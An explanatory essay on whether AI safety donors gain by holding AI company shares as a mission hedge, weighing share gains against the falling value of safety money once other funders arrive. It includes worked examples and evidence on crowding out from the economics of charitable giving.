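# Does Money for AI Safety Lose Value Once AI Progress Becomes Obvious?

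## What is the argument that safety money loses value once AI progress is obvious?

AI safety is the work of preventing advanced AI systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. Some donors who fund this work hold shares in AI companies. They reason that if AI advances quickly, the shares will rise and they will have more to give when the danger is greatest. The objection is that the shares may rise too late. By the time AI progress is obvious to everyone, governments, large foundations and the AI laboratories may already be funding the most important safety work, so the donor's extra money will achieve little.

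### What safety money pays for

Safety money pays for research on how AI systems work internally and how to make them follow their designers' intentions. It also pays for testing models for dangerous abilities, policy work, public advocacy, and courses and fellowships that bring new people into the field. For example, the Future of Life Institute's $119,670 grant *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety* funded Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher in Oxford, to study which projects would do most to reduce the risk from superintelligent machines.

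Money for AI safety comes from charitable foundations, individual donors, governments, and the AI laboratories, which employ their own safety researchers. Many individual donors belong to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out where their money and time do the most good. Much of the debate about when to spend safety money has taken place on that movement's online forum.

A donor choosing between giving now and giving later needs to know how much good one more dollar spent on reducing risks from AI would do at each date, given everything already being spent. The same grant can do far less good in a year when several other funders would make it than in a year when nobody else would.

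### Mission hedging

Mission hedging means holding assets that gain value in the scenarios where a donor's cause needs money most. The name comes from the economist Brigitte Roth Tran, who asked in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2015) how a charitable endowment should invest in a firm whose business runs against the causes it funds. Endowments usually sell their shares in such firms or ignore what the firms do. Roth Tran proposed buying more of these shares than an ordinary investor would. She developed the idea in a 2017 Federal Reserve working paper and published the final version in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2019.

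In the model in Roth Tran's working paper, a foundation wants to reduce a harmful activity, such as smoking. It invests its endowment, a shock changes both the investment returns and the level of the activity, and then the foundation spends the money it has. Let *a* be the money available after the shock and *b* the level of the harmful activity. Other things being equal, tilting the portfolio towards the tobacco company helps if an extra dollar does more good when *b* is high. This condition is ∂²U/∂a∂b > 0, where U measures how good the outcome is by the foundation's values.

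Roth Tran gives two reasons a donation might do more good when the problem is worse. Each further loss may do more harm, as with habitat, where losing the first patch harms a species little and losing the last harms it a great deal. Or the remedy may solve a fixed share of the problem, as when a campaign gets a certain percentage of smokers to quit and so helps more people when more people smoke. In the basic model, the foundation is the only donor. An extended version includes outside donations, but they depend on how objectionable the foundation's portfolio is, not on how bad the problem has become.

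Hauke Hillebrandt applied the idea to AI in *A generalized strategy of mission hedging* (2018). He suggested that people worried about AI might buy shares in the technology companies that could speed up the development of dangerous systems, and give the profits to organisations that guard against them. His worked example is about climate change. A foundation with $1 million faces two equally likely worlds, one with 1 degree of warming and one with 4. Fossil fuel shares earn it $10,000 in the mild world and $60,000 in the hot one, while a diversified portfolio earns $50,000 in either. The fossil fuel shares therefore earn less on average. But Hillebrandt supposes that $1,000 buys 10 quality-adjusted life years (a standard unit of health) in the mild world and 100 in the hot one. On those figures, the fossil fuel shares buy an average of 3,050 life years, against 2,750 for the diversified portfolio.

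That result depends on money doing ten times as much good in the hot world as in the mild one. If $1,000 bought fewer than 40 life years in the hot world, the diversified portfolio would be the better choice, even if money still did more good there than in the mild world.

For AI, the two worlds are a fast one, in which transformative AI comes soon, and a slow one, in which it comes late or not at all. In a July 2021 comment on Hillebrandt's post, Jonas Vollmer adapted the spreadsheet to AI companies and again assumed that money is ten times more useful in the fast world. He said he did this quickly and had not thought very carefully about the numbers.

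Roth Tran described the strategy to the American Economic Association as "a specific strategy for specific foundations", meaning those fighting one particular activity. Donors who give only to AI safety fit that description fairly well. They may also hold AI shares because they think the market undervalues AI. The objection about late payoffs doesn't count against that investment view, but it still applies to how much good the winnings will do.

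### The four premises

The argument uses three terms. Recognition is the period in which an audience comes to accept that AI is transforming the world. An AI-linked asset is one whose price rises with AI progress, such as shares in an AI laboratory or a chip maker. Crowding in happens when new funders enter AI safety after recognition, though economists also use the phrase for public spending that raises private giving.

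1. Recognition brings in other funders.
2. Their money lowers the value of the marginal safety dollar.
3. AI-linked assets make most of their gain at recognition.
4. The gain does not make up for the fall in what each dollar can do.

On this argument, the hedge pays off too late. Suppose a donor's shares quadruple in value as AI progress becomes obvious, while each dollar spent on safety comes to do only a fifth as much good as before. The donor then has four times as much money but can do only four fifths of the good that the original sum would have done earlier.

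Adding other funders to Roth Tran's model shows where the trouble enters. Let m(b) stand for their spending, which grows as the problem grows, and let U now depend on everyone's money together. A rise in *b* changes the value of an extra dollar by

∂²U/∂a∂b + m′(b) · ∂²U/∂a².

The left-hand term favours hedging. The right-hand term is negative because each additional dollar achieves less than the one before it, and it becomes more negative the faster new funders arrive. This argument supports hedging only while the left-hand term outweighs the right-hand one.

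The cases for and against hedging also compare different things. In his 2022 essay *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, Michael Dickens defends the idea that fast progress makes safety money more valuable, though he opposes the hedge for other reasons. He likens research to drawing ideas from an urn, any of which might solve the problem. Fast progress leaves time for only a few draws, so each counts for more than it would under slow progress, when someone else would probably have found the same idea later anyway. Dickens says he "basically made up" the utility functions he uses.

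He compares the fast world with the slow one, while the objection compares two dates inside the fast world, before and after recognition. A safety dollar may therefore be worth more in the fast world than in the slow one, but still be worth less in the fast world's final year than a few years earlier. The comparison between worlds is also open to dispute. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* points out that a longer wait gives people time to build up resources and understand the problem better, though it also judges that work against an AI takeover probably matters most if the wait is two to ten years.

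The argument can also be stated in terms of covariance, the tendency of two quantities to rise and fall together. *When to diversify?*, a forum post on investing to give, notes that the good a donor does equals the size of the portfolio multiplied by the good each dollar does. The expected good is then the product of the two averages plus their covariance. For a donor focused on AI risk, the post assumes a modest positive correlation of 30% between AI shares and the good a dollar does, and finds it plausible to keep about a fifth of the portfolio in such shares. If the four premises hold, 30% is too high, and the true correlation could even be negative.

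The same post tentatively predicts that the largest effects of this kind will be negative and will fall on investments that other donors to the same causes already hold in large amounts. When those investments do well, their owners all have more to give at once, so some of the new money that reduces the value of a hedger's gift may come from other hedgers.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If no new funders come, each safety dollar keeps its value and a richer donor can do more. If new funders come but spend on other things, or on work that opens up further projects, the dollar may hold its value or gain. If the shares rise well before other funders recognize AI progress, the donor can sell and spend in the meantime. A large enough rise would leave the donor ahead even if each safety dollar lost much of its value.

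Whether funders arrive, how their money affects the projects still open to a donor, and when share prices move are all empirical questions. Comparing the gain on shares with the fall in the value of safety money is arithmetic, but the inputs are empirical too. Their quality is uneven because share prices are public, while the amount of risk a grant removed can't be observed directly.

### Recognition by investors, governments and the public

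Investors, governments and the public may recognize AI progress in different years, and the argument depends on who recognizes it first. Share prices rise when enough investors expect large profits from AI, which can happen long before ministers or voters give the subject much thought. Government money comes only after the subject gets political attention and then a budget. Charitable money depends on what wealthy people believe, and some of them are the same investors.

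If investors respond to AI progress well before most safety funders do, AI shares will be expensive while safety work is still short of money. A donor who sells during that period gets the benefit that mission hedging is meant to provide. The premise that the gain comes too late is then false, because the donor can sell at a high price before other funders arrive.

The objection is strongest if one dramatic event convinces everybody at once, because the shares then rise just as the new money appears. It is also strong if governments and the public act first, since the field may fill with money while the donor is still waiting for the shares to rise. The shares might even fall if, as a commenter on Hillebrandt's post imagined, an AI scandal embarrassed the developers and suggested that worse was to come. Hillebrandt doubted that this would matter much to investors, and noted that deaths involving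 self-driving cars had not put them off.

A price can also climb in steps over several years, so some of the payoff comes early. The objection applies only to the payoff that comes late.

### Earlier versions of the argument

Parts of this reasoning appeared in July 2014 in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, where the philosopher Toby Ord asked when work against threats to humanity's survival does the most good. His main reason for waiting was that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, a problem he called nearsightedness. Someone who spent a decade on AI safety might later learn that another risk mattered more, that policy would have been a better approach, or that mainstream AI researchers were going to do the same work anyway.

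Ord weighed this against several reasons for acting early. A change of course helps more the sooner it comes. Skills and influence, once gained, last for years. Some research has to go through many stages in order, and adding people cannot shorten them. Above all, early work can increase the amount of work done later, and he thought an hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred hours eventually. He found it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could have ten times as much. He made these guesses expecting most of the AI risk to be some 25 to 35 years away, based on a survey of experts whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers.

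Ord was writing about labour, and part of his essay supports the hedger. He includes money among the flexible resources worth building up early, because it can be spent on whatever turns out to matter in the last stages. He also notes that invested funds might buy twice as much labour in two or three decades. But twice the labour may not do twice as much good by then, because other people may already be doing the work when the hedger's money arrives.

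Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that, all else being equal, people should prefer to work on reducing risks earlier rather than later, because the timing of the risks is uncertain, extra work has diminishing returns, and more people will probably work on these risks in future. The last two reasons are close to the premises that new funders arrive and that their money makes each further dollar worth less. According to a summary of the paper, people may also be doing too little about scenarios in which AI comes soon, even if those are relatively unlikely, because there will be no time to address them later.

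People had connected this argument to investing by February 2018, in Hillebrandt's post and the comments on it. Hillebrandt warned that fossil fuel shares might keep rising after it was too late to do much about climate change, so the money would arrive when grants were no longer effective. This worry differs from crowding in because it would apply even if there were no other donors. But a commenter that month observed that an industry's growth could reduce a problem's neglectedness by more than it increased the problem's size. Another asked whether some problems "might unlock more funding as they get worse", and suggested looking for assets that rise when the problem worsens but its funding does not grow. AI shares fit that description poorly, because the news that raises their price also reaches people who might fund safety work.

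## When does a late payoff undo the case for holding AI assets?

The case for hedging assumes that a dollar spent on AI safety does more good if AI progress is fast than if it is slow. The objection is that the dollar may lose some of that value once fast progress becomes obvious, because other funders may already have paid for the best projects and there may not be time to finish new ones.

The value ratio, k, is the value of a safety dollar after recognition divided by its value before recognition in the same world. If k is 0.25, the dollar has lost three quarters of its value.

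### A worked example

Suppose the fast world has a probability of 0.25. A dollar spent on safety today does 4 units of good in the fast world and 1 unit in the slow world. The donor can spend the dollar now or invest it in one of two assets. An AI-linked asset returns 5 times the money in the fast world and a third of it in the slow world. An ordinary asset returns 1.5 times the money in both. The two assets have the same expected return, since 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × ⅓ = 1.5, so the AI-linked asset's only advantage is that it pays more in the fast world.

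The expected good from each choice is:

- spending now: 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.75
- AI-linked asset: 0.25 × 5 × 4k + 0.75 × ⅓ × 1 = 5k + 0.25
- ordinary asset: 0.25 × 1.5 × 4k + 0.75 × 1.5 × 1 = 1.5k + 1.125

| k | Spending now | AI-linked asset | Ordinary asset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 | 5.25 | 2.63 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 2.75 | 1.88 |
| 0.30 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.58 |
| 0.27 | 1.75 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
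| 0.25 | 1.75 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.28 |

The AI-linked asset beats the ordinary asset when k is above 0.25, and it beats spending now when k is above 0.30. At k = 0.27, the AI-linked asset is the better investment, but giving the money away today does more good than holding either asset, so a donor who compares only the two assets will miss the best option.

The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let p be the probability of the fast world, and let R_F and R_S be the AI-linked asset's returns in the fast and slow worlds. Let v_F and v_S be the good that a dollar does now in each. The hedge beats an ordinary asset with the same expected return when

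k > v_S / v_F.

The probability and the size of the returns drop out. The hedge moves money from the slow world to the fast one at fair odds, so it helps only if the money does more good where it ends up. The hedge beats spending now when

k > 1/R_F + (1 − p)(1 − R_S)v_S / (p R_F v_F).

The term 1/R_F is the break-even point within the fast world. It equals 0.2 because a fivefold rise in share prices offsets a four-fifths fall in the value of a dollar. The rest of the formula adds 0.1 to make up for the slow world, where the hedger has lost two thirds of the money. At k = 0.27, the hedger does 5.4 units of good in the fast world, compared with 4 from spending now, but this gain is too small to offset the loss in the slow world.

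Caring more about the fast world lowers both thresholds. If a dollar did 10 units of good there instead of 4, they would fall to 0.10 and 0.24, but the threshold for beating spending now can never fall below 0.2 this way. A bigger payoff can lower it further. If the shares rose tenfold in the fast world and nothing else changed, the hedge would beat spending now at any k above 0.15. The asset would then have a higher expected return than the ordinary one, so the donor would also be betting that the market had underpriced AI.

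The example assumes that the donor is risk neutral, meaning that twice the money does twice the good. This is reasonable for someone whose gifts are small compared with the whole field. If a foundation funds much of the field, its own windfall would lower the value of each dollar. The example also assumes that a safety dollar keeps its value in the slow world, and that the donor holds everything until recognition and then spends it. A donor who sells and spends the money before recognition avoids the fall in k. If the shares had doubled by then, each original dollar would do 8 units of good in the fast world.

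These numbers are invented, and few people have tried to estimate the real ones. The 2026 post *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder* makes a rough attempt, comparing money given before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, with money spent during it. It estimates that a billion dollars given to safety nonprofits beforehand does about as much good as cutting the chance of an AI takeover by 0.15 percentage points. The same billion, invested and then spent on computing power for safety work during the explosion, is equivalent to a cut of about 0.04 points if it grows as fast as the community's average investments, and perhaps 0.1 points if the donor invests better. These later figures already include the investment gains, so they imply that growth won't make up for the fall in what money can do, although the post calls them very unstable.

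### Dickens's analysis of hedging

The most detailed analysis of hedging AI progress is Michael Dickens's *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress*. He leaves out the option of spending now and asks how to invest the next dollar. His donor sells a little of an existing holding, such as a large stake in one company, and buys either a basket of AI stocks or the portfolio with the best return for its risk, which the donor can enlarge with borrowed money.

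He focused on the next dollar because he expected effective altruists to need at least ten years to reach an ideal portfolio. In his earlier essay, *A preliminary model of mission-correlated investing*, he concluded that altruists should eventually put 5–20% of their portfolio, adjusted for risk, into assets of this kind. But he thought they should first improve their return for the risk they took.

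The answer depends on how the value of money changes with AI progress, and Dickens tried two utility functions. In the linear one, the value of an extra dollar rises in proportion to AI progress. In the other, "compound-until-AGI", wealth grows until transformative AI arrives at an unknown date, and each dollar has a diminishing chance of making AI safe. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.) Under the compound-until-AGI function, the only inputs he found that favoured hedging were far-fetched, such as a hedge whose returns had a standard deviation of 300%. He thought this function might be more accurate, but used the linear one for the rest of the essay.

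He then needed to know how much AI progress varies. A hedge is worthwhile only if progress can turn out faster or slower than people expect, so the average speed doesn't matter. He estimated standard deviations of between 4% and 20% from the revenues of American industries, scores on machine learning tests and forecasts of AGI.

Dickens also needed to estimate the correlation between AI progress and the assets a donor could buy. Across industries from 1973 to 2013, the average correlation between revenue growth and share returns was 0.21. An index of semiconductor stocks had a correlation of 0.17 with progress on machine learning tests, barely above the S&P 500's 0.15. He concluded that a simple hedge would reach a correlation of 0.3 at best, and treated 0.5 as the upper limit for a carefully built one.

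With these inputs, hedging usually did worse than the alternatives. To beat a global portfolio of stocks and bonds, it needed a correlation of at least 0.25 if the volatility of AI progress was 20%, 0.3 if it was 15% and 0.5 if it was 10%. Under all of Dickens's volatility and correlation estimates, hedging did worse than a factor portfolio, which picks investments for traits such as low prices or recent gains. He thought there was a 70% chance that AI safety donors should not hedge with their next dollar.

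Borrowing explains much of this result. Dickens expected the global portfolio to return 5% a year, or 12% if the donor borrowed enough to raise its volatility to 30%. The factor portfolio would return 19% at the same volatility. He assumed that AI stocks would only match the 7% he expected from the American market, so hedging means accepting a much lower expected return in order to have money at the right time. He wrote that donors who can't borrow should probably hedge. His main text lists a risk aversion of 1.5, but his appendix lists a value of 2, which he says he chose to be generous to hedging.

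### The spreadsheet and the reply

Jonas Vollmer reached a more favourable answer in a 2021 spreadsheet. He assumed that money is ten times more useful in the fast world, where AI companies return 20% a year for ten years, multiplying an investment about sixfold. In the slow world, they do worse than the global market, and their expected return across both worlds is no higher than the market's. On these assumptions, the AI portfolio was worth as much to the donor as earning an extra 2% a year.

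A commenter calculated that the gain becomes a loss of 1.1% a year if only the assumed volatility of AI shares is changed. AI shares are less diversified than the global market, and large swings reduce compound growth because a portfolio that falls by half has to double to recover. If yearly returns vary by 30% instead of 15% and their average stays the same, compound growth falls from 5% to 1.6%. The commenter was only about 60% confident of having set up the calculation correctly. Vollmer answered that a donor could offset the added risk by holding fewer shares overall.

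When the commenter also made money a hundred times more useful in the fast world, hedging was worth an extra 24% a year, even with the lower return. In a later version of the spreadsheet, the best mix found was 8.2% in AI companies and the rest in the global market. The formula in *When to diversify?* multiplies the volatility of the asset, the volatility of what a dollar can do, and the correlation between them. With Dickens's volatilities of 25% for AI shares and 15% for AI progress, and a correlation of 0.3, the benefit is about 1.1% a year, which is similar to Vollmer's.

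None of these calculations includes k. Vollmer's spreadsheet gives money in the fast world the same value whenever the donor spends it. Under Dickens's linear function, money becomes more useful as AI advances, so waiting raises its value. Neither accounts for other funders responding to the same progress. For a risk-neutral donor, Vollmer's tenfold advantage would disappear if k fell to 0.1, because a dollar in the fast world would then do no more good than one in the slow world.

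Dickens addressed part of the timing problem when he noted that a sudden acceleration in AI could bring hedgers huge returns, but only if it came well before AGI, so that they still had time to spend the money. In the comments, he guessed there was a 35% chance that AI would take off slowly enough for donors to spend most of their money, and said the true figure was probably lower. Another commenter suggested that investors might notice what was happening well before AI sped up economic growth, which would let donors sell earlier. In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Dickens (2026) builds the deadline for spending into a model of yearly giving, assuming that his money will stop mattering after the singularity.

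Some of the inputs from 2022 are also out of date. Dickens wrote that AI was a small part of what companies such as Google did and didn't drive their share prices. He expected little from specialist AI funds because all but one were less than four years old. AI now affects share prices much more, so a hedge may track AI progress better than his figure of 0.3 implies. But he also assumed that almost nobody was hedging AI and that the donors' combined portfolio held none of the hedge asset. By 2026, *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder* described AI safety philanthropists as "massively overexposed to Anthropic". Buying AI shares may therefore be worthwhile for a diversified portfolio that holds none, but not for one that already has a very large AI holding.

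### Does money matter more when AI comes soon?

Forethought, a research organisation, tested the assumption behind hedging by comparing three dates for the full automation of AI research: 2027, 2035 and 2045. It judged that people who can start safety work immediately should focus on 2027, but that funders should focus on dates closer to 2035.

In the 2027 scenario, the AI safety community is fairly rich because of its investments in AI companies, but it probably can't spend most of the money well in time, because it takes time to set up organisations and train researchers. Forethought thinks skilled people would be scarcer than money, and finds it hard to see how the field could usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars. It also expects shares in today's leading AI companies to be most valuable in this short scenario, because over a longer period share prices could slump or competitors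 could overtake those companies. The hedge would therefore pay most in the scenario where large sums are hardest to use.

This would make k low even if no new funders arrived. Forethought assumes that the American government has made no major investment in AI safety research by 2027. The money loses value because no time is left to use it. A modest grant made today to researchers who are ready to work could still be very valuable in the same scenario, so the problem is mainly with large sums that arrive late.

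Forethought also estimates how good the future would be if people avoided an AI takeover. In its two sets of estimates, that future is 29% and 54% more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one. A few people are more likely to seize power in the 2027 scenario. By 2045, the main concern is the greater influence of authoritarian governments. In the worked example, a dollar does four times as much good in the 2027 scenario as in the 2035 one. To do that, it would have to remove between 5.2 and 6.2 times as much takeover risk.

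The estimates are weak evidence for any exact ratio. Forethought calls its work a rough research note and says that estimates made on a different day could easily have put a different scenario on top. Still, the estimates show how much the case for hedging depends on an assumption that few people have tested. If a dollar did only as much good in the fast world as in the slow one, the hedge would beat an ordinary asset only if k were above 1, meaning that money gained value after recognition.

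Dickens raised a related doubt in his 2022 essay. If AI safety needs a fixed but unknown amount of research, and AI advances too fast for anyone to finish it in time, an extra dollar is worth less than it would be in a slower world. A donor who believed this would want more money in worlds where AI progress is slow. Dickens set the idea aside because the result depended too heavily on guesses about how much research is needed, and because most people think research matters more when less of it gets done.

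### What if AI shares fall when things go badly?

The worked example uses a single average for all outcomes in a fast world. A short 2026 forum post, *Does EA’s funding base have the wrong correlation structure?*, challenges this, arguing that donations are probably most needed where AGI goes badly and that AI shares are likely to collapse in those same worlds. Donors who hold these shares would then have much less money when it was urgently needed than if AI had gone smoothly.

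Suppose the fast world splits into two equally likely cases. If AI goes smoothly, the shares return 10 times the money and a safety dollar does 2 units of good. If AI goes badly, the shares become worthless and a safety dollar does 6 units. The average return is still 5 and the average value of a dollar is still 4, but the hedge now does only 2.5k + 0.25 units of expected good, because the shares pay out in the smooth case, where a dollar does less good. The hedge beats spending now only if k is above 0.6, twice the earlier threshold, and it beats the ordinary asset only if k is above 0.875.

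The post considers the counterargument that AI shares would most likely fall because AI had turned out to be less powerful than people expected. The donor would then lose money in a world with less to fear, as a hedger intends. The post rejects this on the basis of technical evidence that it doesn't specify. An earlier post, *AI stocks could crash*, says that a crash might come with slower AI progress, which would partly offset the damage, but that prices could also fall without much change in how soon people expect powerful AI. According to *Most donors get risk wrong*, semiconductor and AI hardware stocks lost more than $1 trillion in value in July 2026.

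If AI went wrong without warning, the shares could stay high until the end, and a donor who sold beforehand would still have had money to spend. The objection is stronger for disasters that people can see coming and still do something about. For example, a serious accident might lead governments to restrict AI companies, and the shares would fall just as safety work became urgent.

Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, gives another reason the hedge may cost more than the example assumes. In his model, ordinary investors buy AI stocks to protect themselves against losing income to AI, which pushes up the price. With a 1% chance of a singularity in each period, AI stocks cost roughly twice as much relative to their dividends as other stocks do. The premium shrinks as the risk of extinction rises, since shares pay nothing after extinction. AI agents wrote all of the paper except its preface,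 where Chen warns of minor mathematical errors and one incorrect proposition about a different question, so the exact figure deserves little weight. But the price effect is plausible, and it would lower the expected return for donors who want the same protection. If the AI-linked asset in the original example returned 4 times the money in the fast world instead of 5, holding it would beat spending now only if k were above 0.375.

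The choice of company also matters. A chip maker might profit from fast AI progress whichever lab leads, while shares in one lab pay best if that lab wins. *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder* argues that money is probably worth less in worlds where Anthropic succeeds, partly because other philanthropists will have more of it. Many of Anthropic's shareholders have pledged to give their wealth away.

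## Does other people's safety money make yours worth less?

Other people's money can reduce the value of a donor's gift through saturation or displacement. Saturation means that an extra dollar is worth less once the best projects have funding. Displacement is the amount by which other funders spend less because the donor spent more.

Suppose a donor offers $100,000 to a programme that trains safety researchers. If other people's money already pays for the strongest applicants, the gift will pay to train weaker ones, an effect called saturation. If a foundation was about to give the programme $100,000 and now keeps its money, the donor has displaced the foundation's grant and the programme trains no extra researchers.

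### How saturation and displacement combine

Suppose the amount of useful safety work is proportional to total spending raised to the power 0.3. This exponent comes from a model of spending schedules and is only illustrative here. If total spending is S, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to S^(−0.7). If spending grows tenfold, an extra dollar is worth about 20% of what it was before, since 10^(−0.7) ≈ 0.20, and total useful work only about doubles.

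Now suppose each dollar also leads other funders to spend 50 cents less. Total spending then rises by only 50 cents, so the dollar does half as much good, or about 0.10 of what it did before. If spending grows N times and each dollar displaces d dollars, the value ratio is

k = N^(−0.7) × (1 − d after recognition) / (1 − d before recognition).

The table assumes that there was no displacement before recognition.

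| Growth in total spending | k with no displacement | k if each dollar displaces 50 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 5 times | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 10 times | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 20 times | 0.12 | 0.06 |

In the earlier worked example, holding the AI-linked asset beat spending now only if k was above 0.30. With no displacement, total spending could grow about 5.6 times before k fell to 0.30. If each dollar displaced 50 cents, k would reach that level once total spending doubled.

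These figures depend heavily on the exponent. If spending grows tenfold, an extra dollar keeps 32% of its former value with an exponent of 0.5, and 13% with an exponent of 0.1. The figures also apply only if the new money goes to the same kind of work. A government programme on AI fraud may do little to reduce the value of an extra dollar for research on how to keep control of very capable systems.

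Displacement lowers k only if it increases after recognition. If each dollar already displaced 50 cents before recognition, its value was halved then too, so k stays at 0.20. The loss also depends on what other funders do with the money they save. The calculation assumes that they spend it on something of no value to AI safety. If a foundation puts its 50 cents into another safety project that is 80% as good, the donor's dollar loses a tenth of its value. If an AI laboratory spends the 50 cents on building more powerful systems, the loss could be more than half.

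### Why donors might cancel out each other's gifts

Economists have studied displacement for decades under the name of crowding out. A lower risk from AI is a public good, meaning that everyone benefits regardless of who pays. Peter Warr showed in 1983 that moving income from one contributor to another leaves the total amount of a public good unchanged. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian extended this neutrality result in *On the private provision of public goods* (1986) and worked out when it fails.

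Suppose two donors have $90 each, and each wants to keep as much for themselves as the cause receives in total. Each gives $30, so the cause gets $60 and each donor keeps $60. If $10 moved from the first donor to the second, the first would give $20, the second would give $40, and the cause would still get $60. If a government instead taxed each donor $10 and gave the $20 to the cause, each donor would give $10 less, and the cause would again get $60.

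The proof in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2020) follows the same logic. Each donor adds their own wealth to everyone else's gifts and decides from that sum how large total giving should be. If one donor loses $10 and another gives $10 more, the first donor's sum stays the same, so they want the same total as before.

The result holds only if the transfer goes from one contributor to another and nobody starts or stops giving. In the example, moving $40 would leave the first donor with $50, and that donor would give nothing. The second donor would give $65, so the cause would receive $5 more than before.

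Someone whose AI shares have soared brings new money to the cause without taking it from other donors, so displacement is smaller than in the neutrality result. If an outsider gave $20 to the cause in the example, each donor would cut their gift from $30 to about $23. The cause would gain about $7, and the two donors would in effect keep the other two thirds of the outsider's gift. With nine such donors instead of two, they would together cut their giving by 90 cents for each new dollar.

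Predictions this strong depend on donors knowing what the others are doing. Barbieri and Malueg found that when donors in the model don't know each other's incomes, an outside dollar can displace less than a dollar of donations, exactly a dollar, or more.

The economist James Andreoni objected that the model predicts only the richest person will contribute in a large population, yet many people of ordinary means give to charity. He proposed that people also get a "warm glow" from the act of giving. If so, someone else's dollar can't fully replace their own, and donors cut their gifts by less than the amount others add.

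AI safety donors may fit the original model better than most donors do. Many of them choose charities by asking how much good an extra dollar will do, so they have a reason to withdraw when someone else pays. But the model describes people choosing between giving to the cause and spending on themselves. A foundation has already committed its money to charity, so when it withdraws from one safety project, it may well fund another.

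### What happens when charities receive public grants

*Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?* (Andreoni and Payne, 2011) examined tax returns from 1985 to 2002 for 8,062 American charities in areas such as housing, food and human services. When a charity received a government grant, private donations to it fell by about three quarters of the grant. The paper's text gives the drop as $727 per $1,000 of grant money, while its main results table implies $757.

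A simple comparison would have missed this fall, because a disaster can bring a charity both more public money and more private gifts, which makes it look as though grants attract donors. Andreoni and Payne therefore looked at changes in grants linked to the seniority of a state's members of Congress, which should affect public funding but not private generosity. Without this correction, donations appeared to rise by $25 for every $1,000 in grants.

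Almost all of the loss came from charities cutting their fundraising after they received a grant. Each dollar they cut had been bringing in more than five dollars in donations. Donors didn't appear to withdraw because of the grant. According to the text, a $1,000 grant led a charity to cut fundraising by $137, which cost it $772 in gifts, while donors gave $45 more for other reasons. Counting the savings on fundraising, the charity ended up $410 better off.

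The estimate of the total loss is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly $180 to $1,340 per $1,000. It also depends on which charities are in the sample. Leaving out those concerned with crime and the law lowered the estimate to $548, while adding charities that never received a government grant raised it to $1,233.

Evidence from other countries also suggests that donors often don't withdraw. Andreoni and Payne (2013), in *Crowding Oot*, studied more than 13,000 Canadian charities and found that individual gifts would rise with government grants if fundraising stayed the same. According to NBER's *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, Canadians who gave directly gave more after a grant, perhaps because they took it as a sign of the charity's quality. Individual giving still fell, but the fall came entirely from fundraising events.

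In Britain, researchers compared charities that won National Lottery grants between 2002 and 2005 with charities that applied and failed. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* reports that the grants didn't reduce the winners' other income, and that medium-sized charities gained a little.

Experiments give different results. In a typical one, each participant divides money with a stranger. One version starts with $18 for the participant and $2 for the stranger, and another starts with $15 and $5, as if a government had already moved $3. A participant who cares only about the final division should give exactly $3 less in the second version.

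*Government support and charitable donations* (De Wit and Bekkers, 2017) combined the results of earlier studies. In experiments, private donations fell by an average of 64 cents for each extra dollar of government support. In other data, they rose by an average of 6 cents. About two thirds of all the estimates were negative and one third were positive.

One likely reason for the difference is that participants in an experiment can see what the government has given, while most donors don't know how much public money a charity receives. An American study described by IZA World of Labor supports this explanation. When states used lottery revenue to fund education, private gifts to education fell by 8%, partly because states advertised where the lottery money went. But what donors know may not explain everything. *Crowding-out or crowding-in*, by de Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking, reviews four theories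 of how public money affects donations and finds that none accounts for such scattered results.

AI safety has few large funders, and they often know what the others are paying for. Their situation is therefore closer to the experiments than an ordinary donor's choice of a food bank is, and displacement of 50 cents on the dollar seems plausible among them. The evidence on fundraising suggests a more practical danger, which is that a safety organisation may stop looking for other money after it receives a large gift. A donor could make continued fundraising a condition of the gift. Andreoni and Payne suggest a similar rule for public grants that would require charities to match part of the grant with new private donations.

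Donors may also move to neighbouring causes. *Government Expenditures and Philanthropic Donations* (de Wit, 2017) found support across 19 countries for the idea that public spending on health and social protection drives donors towards fields such as the environment, international aid and the arts. De Wit considers the evidence inconclusive with so few countries. The equivalent in AI safety would be private donors moving into advocacy once governments paid for testing AI models. Their money would still do some good for AI safety.

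These studies all measure donations, not how much good the money did. A charity that loses $727 in donations after a $1,000 grant has more money than before, but the figures don't show whether it helps more people. Most of the studies also look at how private donors respond to government money, while an AI safety donor also needs to know whether governments and laboratories will spend less because the donor has already paid.

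### Which work would laboratories do anyway?

A forum post from September 2026 applies this kind of reasoning to AI laboratories. It describes two equilibria, or levels of safety effort that the world tends to return to after someone pushes it away from them.

The first equilibrium comes from AI companies' commercial interests. Safety work protects a company's reputation and helps it avoid lawsuits and regulation, so the company will pay for safety until another dollar spent on it brings in no more profit than a dollar spent on making its AI more capable. If a donor pays for some of this work, the company can cut its own safety spending by the same amount and still reach the same level of safety.

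For example, any company selling AI models needs to train them not to take harmful actions. According to the post, outside funding for this work makes almost no difference if the company would have paid for it anyway. It may even do slight harm, because the company can spend what it saves on competing with its rivals. The same applies to funding outside researchers whose results a laboratory would soon have produced itself.

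Full displacement is an extreme case, because it requires a company to know about the outside work, be able to use it, and be willing to cut its own budget in response. Outside researchers may also do the work earlier or better than the company would have. The author similarly allows that people who care about catastrophic risks may add value, since a company acting only for commercial reasons might hide problems instead of solving them.

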